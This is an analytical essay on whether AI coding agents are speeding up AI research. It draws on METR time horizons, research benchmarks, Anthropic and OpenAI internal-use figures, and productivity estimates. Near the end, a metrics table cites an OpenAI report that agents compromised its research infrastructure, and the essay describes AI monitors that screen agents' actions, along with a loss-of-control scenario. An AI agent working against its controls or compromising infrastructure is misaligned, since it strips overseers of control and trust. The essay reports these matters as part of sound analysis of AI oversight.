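Some research work shares the advantages of commercial coding. Making a program run faster without changing its output is much the same job whether the program handles payroll or trains a model, and checking the result takes minutes. Choosing between two research directions is very different, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good, and usually nobody finds out how the rejected direction would have gone.

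Companies can also develop agents' AI research skills directly, without relying on carry-over from customers' work. Toner and colleagues point out that AI research tasks are among the most familiar to model developers, so developers naturally build and test models in ways that suit those tasks. An agent's skill at research engineering may therefore come partly from direct practice, which makes it hard to tell how much came from paid software work.

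### METR's time horizons

METR produces the best-known outside measure of what agents can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt a set of software tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. An agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form, the curve gives the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* as

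*P* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*).

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, since *P* is one half when *t* equals *h*, and *k* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* × 0.25^(1/*k*), which is a quarter of *h* if *k* is 1 and about a tenth if *k* is 0.6. The gap between the two horizons matters to anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised. Early in 2026 the best 80% horizon was 1 hour 10 minutes, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), while the best 50% horizons were between five and twelve hours.

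GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people from 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so a 50% horizon of two hours doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on every two-hour task. The people METR timed had no prior knowledge of the project, so it compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in that time, not to two hours of an established employee's day.

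METR first reported in March 2025 that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks in January, growth looked faster, with the horizon doubling every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The table gives the newer estimates.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
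| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The last interval is so wide because METR had few very long tasks. It had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, forecast that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she already considered that too conservative, though she didn't take the 12-hour figure literally. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

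*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the measure with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, but they fit the earlier ones. Going from one hour, when Claude Sonnet 3.7 was released, to forty takes 5.3 doublings, or about 19 months at that pace, which leads to September 2026.

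The statistician William Fithian has criticized the curve itself. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), he refitted data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. He found that difficulty hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. This undermines the early history more than the recent trend, because the relationship is close to linear above 30 minutes and the leading models' time horizons have been above that since early 2025.

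When METR (2026) tried other reasonable ways of fitting the curve in March, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 35% and the 80% horizons rose by up to 100%. Even errors of that size are small compared with a rise from one hour to a work week. The choice of tasks is a larger limitation. METR's original suite consists mostly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity problems with clear instructions and automatic scoring, the conditions under which commercial coding agents should do best. The suite is therefore good evidence that agents can do steps 3 to 5 of the experiment, but weak evidence about the other steps.

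### Benchmarks built for AI research

METR's RE-Bench, from November 2024, directly compares AI agents with human experts on research engineering. It has seven tasks, such as speeding up a training script, each with a working starting point and an automatic score. Experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. When both had two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. The experts pulled ahead at eight hours, and at 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents reached a decent solution quickly but gained little from more time.

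Those agents ran on 2024 models. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was doing very well on RE-Bench. Its time horizon fell by 40% when METR excluded public tasks from its suite, a drop METR attributed to the model's high RE-Bench scores. Other models performed about the same with or without the public tasks. Some of the 40% could reflect memory, because a model may have seen solutions to public tasks in training. Even if memory played no part, RE-Bench covers only the middle of a research project, because METR wrote the question and the scoring rule, and each result comes back within hours.

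PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, covers more steps. An agent receives one of 20 machine learning papers and has to reproduce its main results, writing all the code from scratch. The papers' authors helped break the work into 8,316 small items, and another AI model grades each one. The best agent at the time scored 21%. On three of the papers, machine learning PhDs scored 41% after 48 hours of work, while OpenAI's o1 scored 27%, though it had been ahead in the early hours. The agent has to design many details that the paper leaves out, but it doesn't have to find the idea, and it knows from the start that the idea worked, which researchers usually don't know when they test a new one.

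In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, some of them centred on research. The model solved several that no public model METR had tested could solve, although it occasionally misread subtle instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It added that the 38 tasks were too easy to show the limit of the model's ability.

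METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.1 in September on Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report on it, and on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun. The original speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard in as little time as possible, and METR's version adds constraints. Of all these tests, the speedrun is most like the learning-rate experiment, because an agent has to think of changes, try them and keep the ones that help. But each trial is short, and the agent works toward a single number that somebody else chose. A change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one.

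METR (2026) rated Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, based mainly on the speedrun and information from Anthropic. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but wasn't certain. Anthropic could review and edit the text of these summaries before METR signed off on them. That would be a serious weakness if the conclusions were flattering, but the doubts about full automation remained in the final text.

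### Research judgement

Evaluators have begun to test judgement directly, by having people grade the work. In METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. A year earlier, models' designs had been "clearly below the bar", while newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". Newsroom America also reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. These two statements are hard to reconcile, and the cautious reading is that the best designs are close to being worth a researcher's time. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

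Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested six models on real tasks from its own work (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The six included the two models with the highest overall scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, but none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Some of the gap exists because employees know the organisation and its previous reports, but an agent running a research project for a company would need to pick up the same sort of background.

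In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that figures from real work discredit the long horizons altogether. He compares METR-style horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published on their internal use of AI. By his numbers, the internal horizons at 80% success are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons implied by the same models' benchmark scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

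Naam is right that a work week on METR's tasks isn't a work week in a company. But his benchmark horizons are estimates from a general index, not METR's measurements. An 80% threshold is also harsh on messy work. If more than one request in five fails because it was impossible or badly explained, no agent can reach 80% at any task length, however capable it is. His comparison is better evidence of how unreliable agents are on the jobs employees give them than of how hard a job they can do with good instructions. That unreliability matters a lot for the incentive claim, because a 12-minute horizon at 80% leaves people with plenty of checking to do.

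On some research tasks, human judgement isn't hard to match. In an experiment that Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite, Wen and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing ideas from published AI papers and asked human experts and AI systems which idea in each pair had performed better. Experts in language processing picked the winner 49% of the time, no better than chance. An AI system trained on 6,000 such pairs got 64% on the same questions, while ordinary frontier models of the time did no better than chance. So skill at coding didn't by itself give the models this judgement, but training aimed at it did, at least where thousands of past results were available to learn from. The experiment didn't test whether the models could think of the ideas in the first place, which is what researchers find hardest.

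### An early feedback loop, or better tools

Toner and colleagues describe two ways to interpret AI tools that help build better AI tools. To some people at their workshop, the tools look like the beginning of the self-improvement loop that I. J. Good described. To others, they are more like modern programming languages, which replaced machine code, or spreadsheets, which replaced paper. Those made programmers and accountants much faster without taking over their jobs. On one version of this second view, which their report calls the expanding pie, researchers keep discovering new kinds of work that AI can't yet do, so progress may be very fast while people stay at the centre of it.

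The workshop's organisers doubted that evidence would settle the matter in advance, because each side can explain away contrary evidence. When agents fail at a simple task, those who expect fast progress can blame the software around the model and predict a quick fix. Those who expect slow progress can discount a growing list of successes because the tasks automated first were the easy ones to specify and check. For now, the benchmarks above support this second explanation. But according to the same report, data on the higher levels of research may appear only shortly before full automation, so weak results on judgement today offer only limited reassurance.

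METR then tried to measure the effect on research itself. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff examined internal evidence at the company and estimated that capabilities there had improved about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before. They would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). Lifland and colleagues, who make forecasts at the AI Futures Project, responded by predicting that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027.

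Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated what it would take to double the growth rate of effective computing power. She had no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version. A model's effective computing power is its actual computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, so the growth rates of the two add up. If computing power keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast as before for the combined growth rate to double. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which follows if computing power supplied between a third and a half of past growth.

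Developing new algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so progress grows with the square root of labour. Allowing for some uncertainty, she uses a speed-up of 2 to 3 times, which would take 4 to 9 times as much labour. Because ideas get harder to find as work proceeds, she raises the present labour figure to about 10 times, close to what Anthropic's staff informally report.

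The result depends heavily on the equal weighting. A 2.5-times speed-up would need 3.7 times the labour if labour had a weight of 70%, and 21 times if it had a weight of 30%.

A tenfold gain would be hard to explain by help with coding alone. Amdahl's law implies that a team becomes ten times faster only if agents speed up at least 90% of its work. Even a fourfold gain requires speeding up at least 75%. So if Cotra is roughly right, agents already help with a good part of designing and interpreting experiments, and the benchmarks of judgement understate their ability. Alternatively, the estimated doubling may be too high, or AI may have contributed less to it than METR believes.

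There is some reason to doubt the estimate. METR tracked capabilities at Anthropic with an internal version of Epoch's index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Benchmarks favour tasks with checkable answers, and reinforcement learning has produced the fastest gains on those tasks. Part of the doubling could therefore come from models improving faster at what the index measures best.

The speed-up also doesn't show that the loop will keep accelerating. Tom Davidson divides the loop into three stages, in which better AI adds research labour, labour adds to total research effort, and effort produces better AI. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) took METR's findings as strong evidence on the first stage, since a moderate rise in capability had brought a big rise in labour. He changed his mind only slightly on the second. A doubling without a shortage of computing power rules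 out the most pessimistic views, but he thinks a shortage was always more likely to slow progress later. Such a shortage would make steps 1 and 7 of the experiment more valuable, because a team with unlimited code and a fixed number of chips has to choose well what to run.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and which findings depended on the redacted evidence. According to METR, much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were still unsure how to interpret it as a whole.

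## 2026: what the companies report from using their own coding agents

Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI do much of their work with the agents their companies sell, sometimes running models that customers can't yet use. In 2026 both companies published figures on how much those agents contribute. The largest figures measure the amount of code, and they greatly overstate how much the agents speed up research.

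### Selling the agent and using it

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its Codex agent, and said the model had helped create itself. The Codex team had used early versions to debug the model's training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. People still designed the model and decided to train it. Customers buy the agent to do similar maintenance on their own software.

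By August, agents were doing a wider range of work than in January. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the text that agents produced for the company's research staff into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category. Every category had grown by August, with notable rises in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction. In terms of the learning-rate experiment from the previous section, agents spread from step 3, changing the code, into step 4, but hardly at all into step 7, deciding what deserves a larger test.

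Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts also declined in one of the main channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those questions went instead. This evidence is indirect but hard to inflate, because researchers presumably went wherever they got an answer fastest.

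Anthropic describes a similar case. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time on the running jobs, found the debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. Claude took about two hours to do what the company says would normally be two to three days of work. A customer with a crashing server could make the same request of the same product.

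### Claude's share of the code

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that, as of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase (added to the shared version that everyone works from). The share was in the low single digits before Claude Code's first release in February 2025. In its October filing, the company reported a share above 90% for September, according to Notimerica's *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026).

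The step from 80% to 90% may be smaller than it looks. Anthropic's leaders had already been saying 90% or more in public, a figure that includes scripts and experimental code. For the 80% figure, Anthropic counted only lines merged to production that it could trace to Claude, and it counted automatically generated files as human-written.

| Period | Claude's share of the code | Code per engineer, compared with 2024 |
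| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | low single digits | 1 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | over 80% (May) | 8 times |
| Third quarter of 2026 | over 90% (September) | over 45 times |

Anthropic gives two baselines for the 8. It compares recent output with 2021–2025 in its introduction and with 2024 alone later. They can't both be exact, because output per engineer began to climb in 2025, so an average that includes that year should be higher than the 2024 level. The 2024 baseline is better because output per engineer had been flat for the four years up to then, and because the figure of 45 uses the same year.

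If the 8-fold and 45-fold figures measure the same thing, code per engineer rose more than fivefold from one quarter to the next. TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) mistakenly presented the 45-fold figure as a rise in productivity. Anthropic had already called the 8-fold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

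If an engineer merges 45 times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes 90% of it, the other 10% is still 4.5 times an engineer's entire output in 2024. Engineers who now mostly direct and review aren't typing that much more than before, so either Claude's true share is nearer 98% or other programs generate much of the rest.

Some of the additional code is also work that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of API errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic had left such jobs undone for years because they weren't worth an engineer's time, so they add less to the company's progress than the four-year estimate suggests.

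Other companies publish less. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan and colleagues, reports that Alphabet, Google's parent, says AI generates half of Google's new code. In April 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, put the share at 20% to 30% in some of his company's projects. Both figures are weak evidence about AI research, because most of the code at Google and Microsoft serves other products, such as search, maps and office software. A much larger share of Anthropic's code is for building and running its models.

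### Tests and ratings of Claude's research

Anthropic runs the same test of research engineering on each model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

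Anthropic can't expect a 52-fold speedup on its real training runs, because the possible gain depends on how slow the code was to begin with, and engineers have already worked hard on the code for frontier models. The company points out that the useful comparison is between models, or between a model and a person, on the same starting code. By that comparison, the improvement in eleven months is very large, though it was measured on the kind of checkable task that suits agents best.

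Anthropic has also tested Claude on a more open problem, whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% matched the weak model's own performance, and 100% matched the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers scored about 23% after roughly a week. A group of Claude agents designed every experiment themselves and scored 97% after 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000 in computing, or $22.50 an hour. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

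To test Claude's judgement, the company went through real sessions from early 2026 and picked 129 moments when a researcher took a direction that turned out to be a detour. It showed Claude the work up to each point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whose choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

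Anthropic acknowledges that the researcher was already wrong at these moments. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong move, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If a model has the better suggestion 64% of the time when researchers go astray and 20% of the time when they don't, it would have the better suggestion at least half the time overall only if researchers went astray at more than two-thirds of their decisions, which seems very unlikely. The judge also couldn't see where Claude's suggestions would have led, because nobody tried them.

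### The 26% figure

Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, according to an index the company published in September. Claude did none of the work entirely by itself. The index appeared in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also measures how well Anthropic oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power. Campbell (2026) reported on the index in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

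IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then examined how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated each kind on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and a person only supervises. More than 90% of the work was rated as collaboration between people and AI or higher.

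The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably real, since other measures of internal use also rose steeply. The exact level is less reliable. A model rated the contribution of another copy of itself, and the tasks came from written records, which capture code changes better than conversations in which people drop a bad idea. Missing those conversations would make the share of work that Claude leads look too high.

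The 26% figure doesn't measure speed either. If the work that Claude leads had taken 26% of people's time before and now took none, and nothing else changed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Work that people and AI share must also go faster, but the index doesn't measure by how much.

In the terms of the earlier formula, Anthropic has cut supervision time per hour of agent work largely by giving the checking to other AI systems. One system checks agents' actions before they happen. It blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions that Anthropic analysed for August, or over 21,000 actions. Another system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. People read only the 50 or so with the highest priority, or about one in 2,000.

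### Internal use at customers' prices

OpenAI measures its researchers' use of agents at API prices, which is what a customer would pay for the same use. By mid-August 2026 the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 of computing a day, and those at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000. Reading values off OpenAI's chart, Willison (2026) put the median near zero in February, at about $150 in June and at about $600 by late August. He guessed that the steep rise from late July came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, part of the rise could reflect a higher price per token instead of more work.

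Over 21 working days, $600 a day comes to $12,600 a month, about eight times the roughly $1,500 that the heaviest 5% of Claude Code users at Anthropic's large customers cost their employers. The comparison is rough because it sets one company's researchers against another's customers, but it suggests how much people use agents when they aren't billed for it.

OpenAI also counts running time. Until June 2026, all the agents in its research organisation together ran for fewer hours than its people worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human labour. This is close to the ratio of agent time to supervision time, *L*/*s*, from the account of pricing, except that it divides by the whole working day. If researchers spend a quarter of their day supervising agents, *L*/*s* is about 12. The agents still need steering, though: in the six months to July, more than half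 of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one intervention. (OpenAI counts managers and infrastructure staff as researchers here.)

OpenAI's *The work now within reach*, which is about what agents let customers do, repeats the 3.1 figure, so a measure of the company's research also serves as advertising for its product. OpenAI's own use of agents also grew fastest in research. Its *How agents are transforming work* reports that median output among active users in the research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025, compared with 27 times in engineering and 13 times in the legal department. Multiples this large depend on a low starting point, but they show that research wasn't trailing ordinary programming.

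In its S-1, Anthropic values its internal use of Claude in the same way. According to Neely (2026), in *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)*, the value of this use at list prices grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, doubling about once a month. In April the monthly value passed the company's monthly personnel expense, excluding stock-based pay.

That doesn't mean Anthropic spent more on Claude than on its staff's salaries, because the company doesn't pay itself the list price and the filing doesn't give the real cost of its internal use. That cost isn't trivial, though, because Anthropic was renting computing at short notice in the third quarter. It probably had little capacity to spare, so any token its staff used was one it couldn't sell.

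### Why ten times the code isn't ten times the research

Suppose a team spends 4 working days writing the code for a round of experiments, 1 day reviewing it and 15 days on the runs, mostly waiting for chips. If agents let the team write the code ten times as fast, the round takes 0.4 + 1 + 15 = 16.4 days instead of 20, so the team completes rounds only about 1.2 times as fast.

A sensible team would write its next round of experiments while the current one runs, but then the available chips limit how many it can finish. If its share of the cluster can handle 20 experiments a month and the team was already writing 20, it will still finish only 20 when agents let it write 200. The extra code helps if the team can tell which 20 of the 200 are most promising, but that takes the kind of judgement agents have so far shown least. Agents can also reduce the chip time each experiment needs, and if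 they halve it, the team can finish 40 a month. A test of how well Claude speeds up training code is therefore more relevant to the pace of research than a count of lines of code.

Both companies describe bottlenecks of this kind. Anthropic says that human code review has become one, and that its staff now generate far more ideas than it can pursue. OpenAI reports that experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 were the highest since it began counting in January 2025, but its computing power had also grown a great deal, so it is unclear how much the agents contributed.

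In August, OpenAI's researchers seem to have had more experiments ready than chips to run them on. New security rules restricted work on Astra on August 7. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59.2%, and increases for other models offset about 85% of that drop. Researchers could hardly have put that many chips to use within a week unless they already had other work waiting.

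### Surveys, trials and the company's own estimate

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have done anyway. Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower.

METR has good reason to distrust such answers. In early 2025 it ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks allowed AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

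The trial provides little evidence about agents in late 2026, because the tools have changed so much since. In METR's 2026 follow-up, many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some withheld the tasks on which they expected it to help most. Programmers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, but both results were consistent with no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because the missing tasks were the ones AI was most likely to speed up.

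The gap between belief and measurement in the 2025 trial is still relevant. The programmers thought they were working 1.25 times as fast but were working 0.84 times as fast, so they overrated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff did the same, their estimated fourfold gain would be about 2.7. People at an AI company have more practice with agents than most programmers, which would make their true gain larger but not necessarily make their estimates more accurate.

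In May, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assessed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research. METR cited its own evidence that people answer such surveys poorly. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

Under Cotra's square-root rule, research speeds up less than output does. A fourfold gain in output would make algorithms improve twice as fast, and a 2.7-fold gain would make them improve about 1.6 times as fast. This agrees with Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, in which the company judged that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

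METR's October estimate that the pace had doubled is consistent with the company's figure, because METR credited AI with only about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 0.8 of the increase, the pace would have been 1.2 without AI, so AI made the work 2/1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast. However, METR's range is wide, and METR relied on evidence from inside the company.

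A gain of 1.5 to 2 times is far below 45 times, but it would still be a major change in how quickly a frontier company can improve its models. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reported that some observers suspected hype because Anthropic released the June figures so soon before its planned share sale. Investors would surely find 8 times as much code more exciting than research that is less than twice as fast. Anthropic published both figures and attached caveats to guard against misuse of the larger one, but many people still misused it.

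### Better measures

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan and colleagues, proposes a set of metrics because benchmarks can't show what happens inside a company. It recommends using several together, since each has its own weaknesses. The table pairs some of them with the nearest figures the companies published in 2026.

| Proposed metric | What it would help to show | Nearest company figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
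| Staff surveys | How much faster people think they work | Anthropic's poll of 130 employees |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Whether people still make the important choices | OpenAI's finding that planning is a tiny share of agents' output |
| Reviews of past oversight | How many errors got past the checks | Anthropic's estimate that automatic review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai |
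| Incidents of AI subversion | How often agents work against their controls | OpenAI's report that agents compromised its research infrastructure in July |
| Distribution of computing power | What the company's chips are for | Anthropic's breakdown for one week in July |
| Capital's share of research spending | How far machines are replacing paid staff | Anthropic's internal use at list prices, set against personnel expense |

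Capital's share rises when spending on computing grows relative to salaries, which can happen because agents are replacing researchers or because a company is training a bigger model. Researcher headcount and the breakdown of computing power help distinguish the two causes. If the share rises while headcount falls and more chips go to running agents, automation is the likely cause.

The most useful missing data is on how researchers divide their time. *Research acceleration* and *When AI builds itself* report tokens, lines of code and running hours, but not the hours people spend writing code, checking it, choosing experiments and waiting. The Amdahl calculation requires those hours, which would also show which tasks hold research back as agents take over the rest. Chan and colleagues think collecting this data would take only somewhat more effort than counting staff or chips, and suggest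 that outside groups build the time-tracking software.

They also recommend tracking safety research separately from capabilities research, because progress in safety is harder to measure and so may be harder to speed up. A company could start by comparing its safety teams' answers to staff surveys with everyone else's. For figures too sensitive to publish, such as the breakdown of computing power, they propose that companies report confidentially to governments, which could then release industry-wide totals.

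## What the companies tell investors, staff and the public about the link

A company that accepted the incentive claim, and said so, would have to make four statements:

- (a) The coding agent it sells is also the tool its own researchers use.
- (b) Revenue pays for its research.
- (c) Automated AI research is dangerous.
- (d) Revenue therefore pulls the company toward that danger.

Someone can believe (a), (b) and (c) and still reject (d), perhaps because they think competition would have produced the same pace without paying customers. The audience matters too, because a company has different reasons to be frank with the public, its employees and prospective shareholders.

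### Anthropic to the public

In May 2026 Anthropic set out the research agenda of the Anthropic Institute, its in-house group for studying the effects of AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes the institute as part research arm and part early-warning system. One of the agenda's four areas is AI-driven research and development, including recursive self-improvement. Anthropic also promised to publish more about how much AI had sped up its own work.

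Anthropic did so on June 4 in *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company. Many of the figures on internal use in the previous section come from this essay. It presents the history of AI development at Anthropic as a timeline. Until 2023, people wrote code and documents on their laptops, as at any other technology company. Then staff began to paste snippets from chatbots into their editors. From 2025, coding agents wrote and edited whole files, and now autonomous agents run code and hand hours of work to other agents. In the last stage, "Closing the loop", dated "20XX?", agents build and train new models themselves.

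Apart from the last stage, the timeline also roughly matches what Anthropic sold in those years. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) described the same sequence as a product history, in which a better chatbot led to coding agents, which led to autonomous ones. When Anthropic tested Claude's research judgement, it drew the test cases from its researchers' Claude Code sessions. The company clearly tells the public that its researchers use the product it sells.

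Favaro and Clark write that a conservative reading of the evidence implies "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never learns to choose research problems. They expect readers to object that people still choose the problems and that choosing them is the important part. They reply that big new ideas in AI arrive years apart. In between, they say, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at that kind of work.

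That last step is doubtful. Favaro and Clark suppose that choosing directions is a single-digit percentage of the work. If it is 5% and Claude takes over the rest, each researcher can steer 20 times as much work as before. Under Cotra's square-root rule, algorithms would improve about 4.5 times as fast. This huge gain would happen only once. For progress to continue to accelerate, the 5% would have to keep shrinking, or better models would have to help in some other way, such as by cutting the computing power each experiment needs.

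The essay describes three possible futures. The trend might stall, AI might do nearly everything while people set directions and judge results, or AI systems might build their successors by themselves. Favaro and Clark think a stall is unlikely because every ability they can measure has kept improving. They expect people to keep setting directions for now. They are least certain about what would happen to alignment if people stopped doing so. Models might find new solutions, or the rare faults in today's models might compound from one generation to the next, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them".

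The word "revenue" doesn't appear in the essay. Favaro and Clark describe the pressure on companies as "competitive and geopolitical". They write that any company that kept going during a pause could inherit the lead, which gives each an enormous incentive to cheat. This explains the danger by rivalry between developers and leaves out customers. But a company with a worse model loses sales as well as prestige, so some of the competitive pressure must come through revenue. The essay also doesn't mention that the agents speeding up Anthropic's research were its main business.

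Fortune (2026) simplified the message by writing that Anthropic was "urging an industrywide pause", but Favaro and Clark had asked for the world to have the option to pause and had set conditions for Anthropic to take part. Clark told Axios that AI progress would speed up in the coming years, contrary to some popular opinion. He also wanted lawmakers to understand recursive self-improvement before they began hearing about it in earnest.

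### What staff say

Companies rarely publish what they tell their employees about the link. The closest example comes from Favaro and Clark, who published remarks from internal discussions at Anthropic, with permission, as the views of individuals.

One employee said that now "humans have ideas, and the models are able to implement, test and evaluate them" about ten times faster than before. Another had not written any code for about five months. A third missed the small favours colleagues used to ask of each other, such as help getting a script to run, which people now ask Claude for. Another felt on good days that nothing they did mattered, and on bad days, when everything broke, that they had lost track of what they had been doing.

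The last remark shows how falling supervision time can feel to the supervisor. An engineer who no longer knows what the agents did can't review their work well, and Anthropic later formally gave its investors the same warning. None of the printed remarks mentions customers or money, but this is weak evidence of what staff think because Anthropic chose which remarks to print.

### Anthropic to investors

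Three days before the essay appeared, Anthropic announced that it had sent US regulators a confidential draft of the document it would need to sell shares. It gave almost no details. It had not set a price or a number of shares, and it might not go ahead with the sale.

A draft of Anthropic's IPO prospectus leaked in late September. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth*, reported that the company took in $4.6 billion in revenue in 2025 and spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure, three times as much as in 2024. Anthropic had been hurrying to secure more computing power because products like Claude Code had brought a sudden rise in users and left it short.

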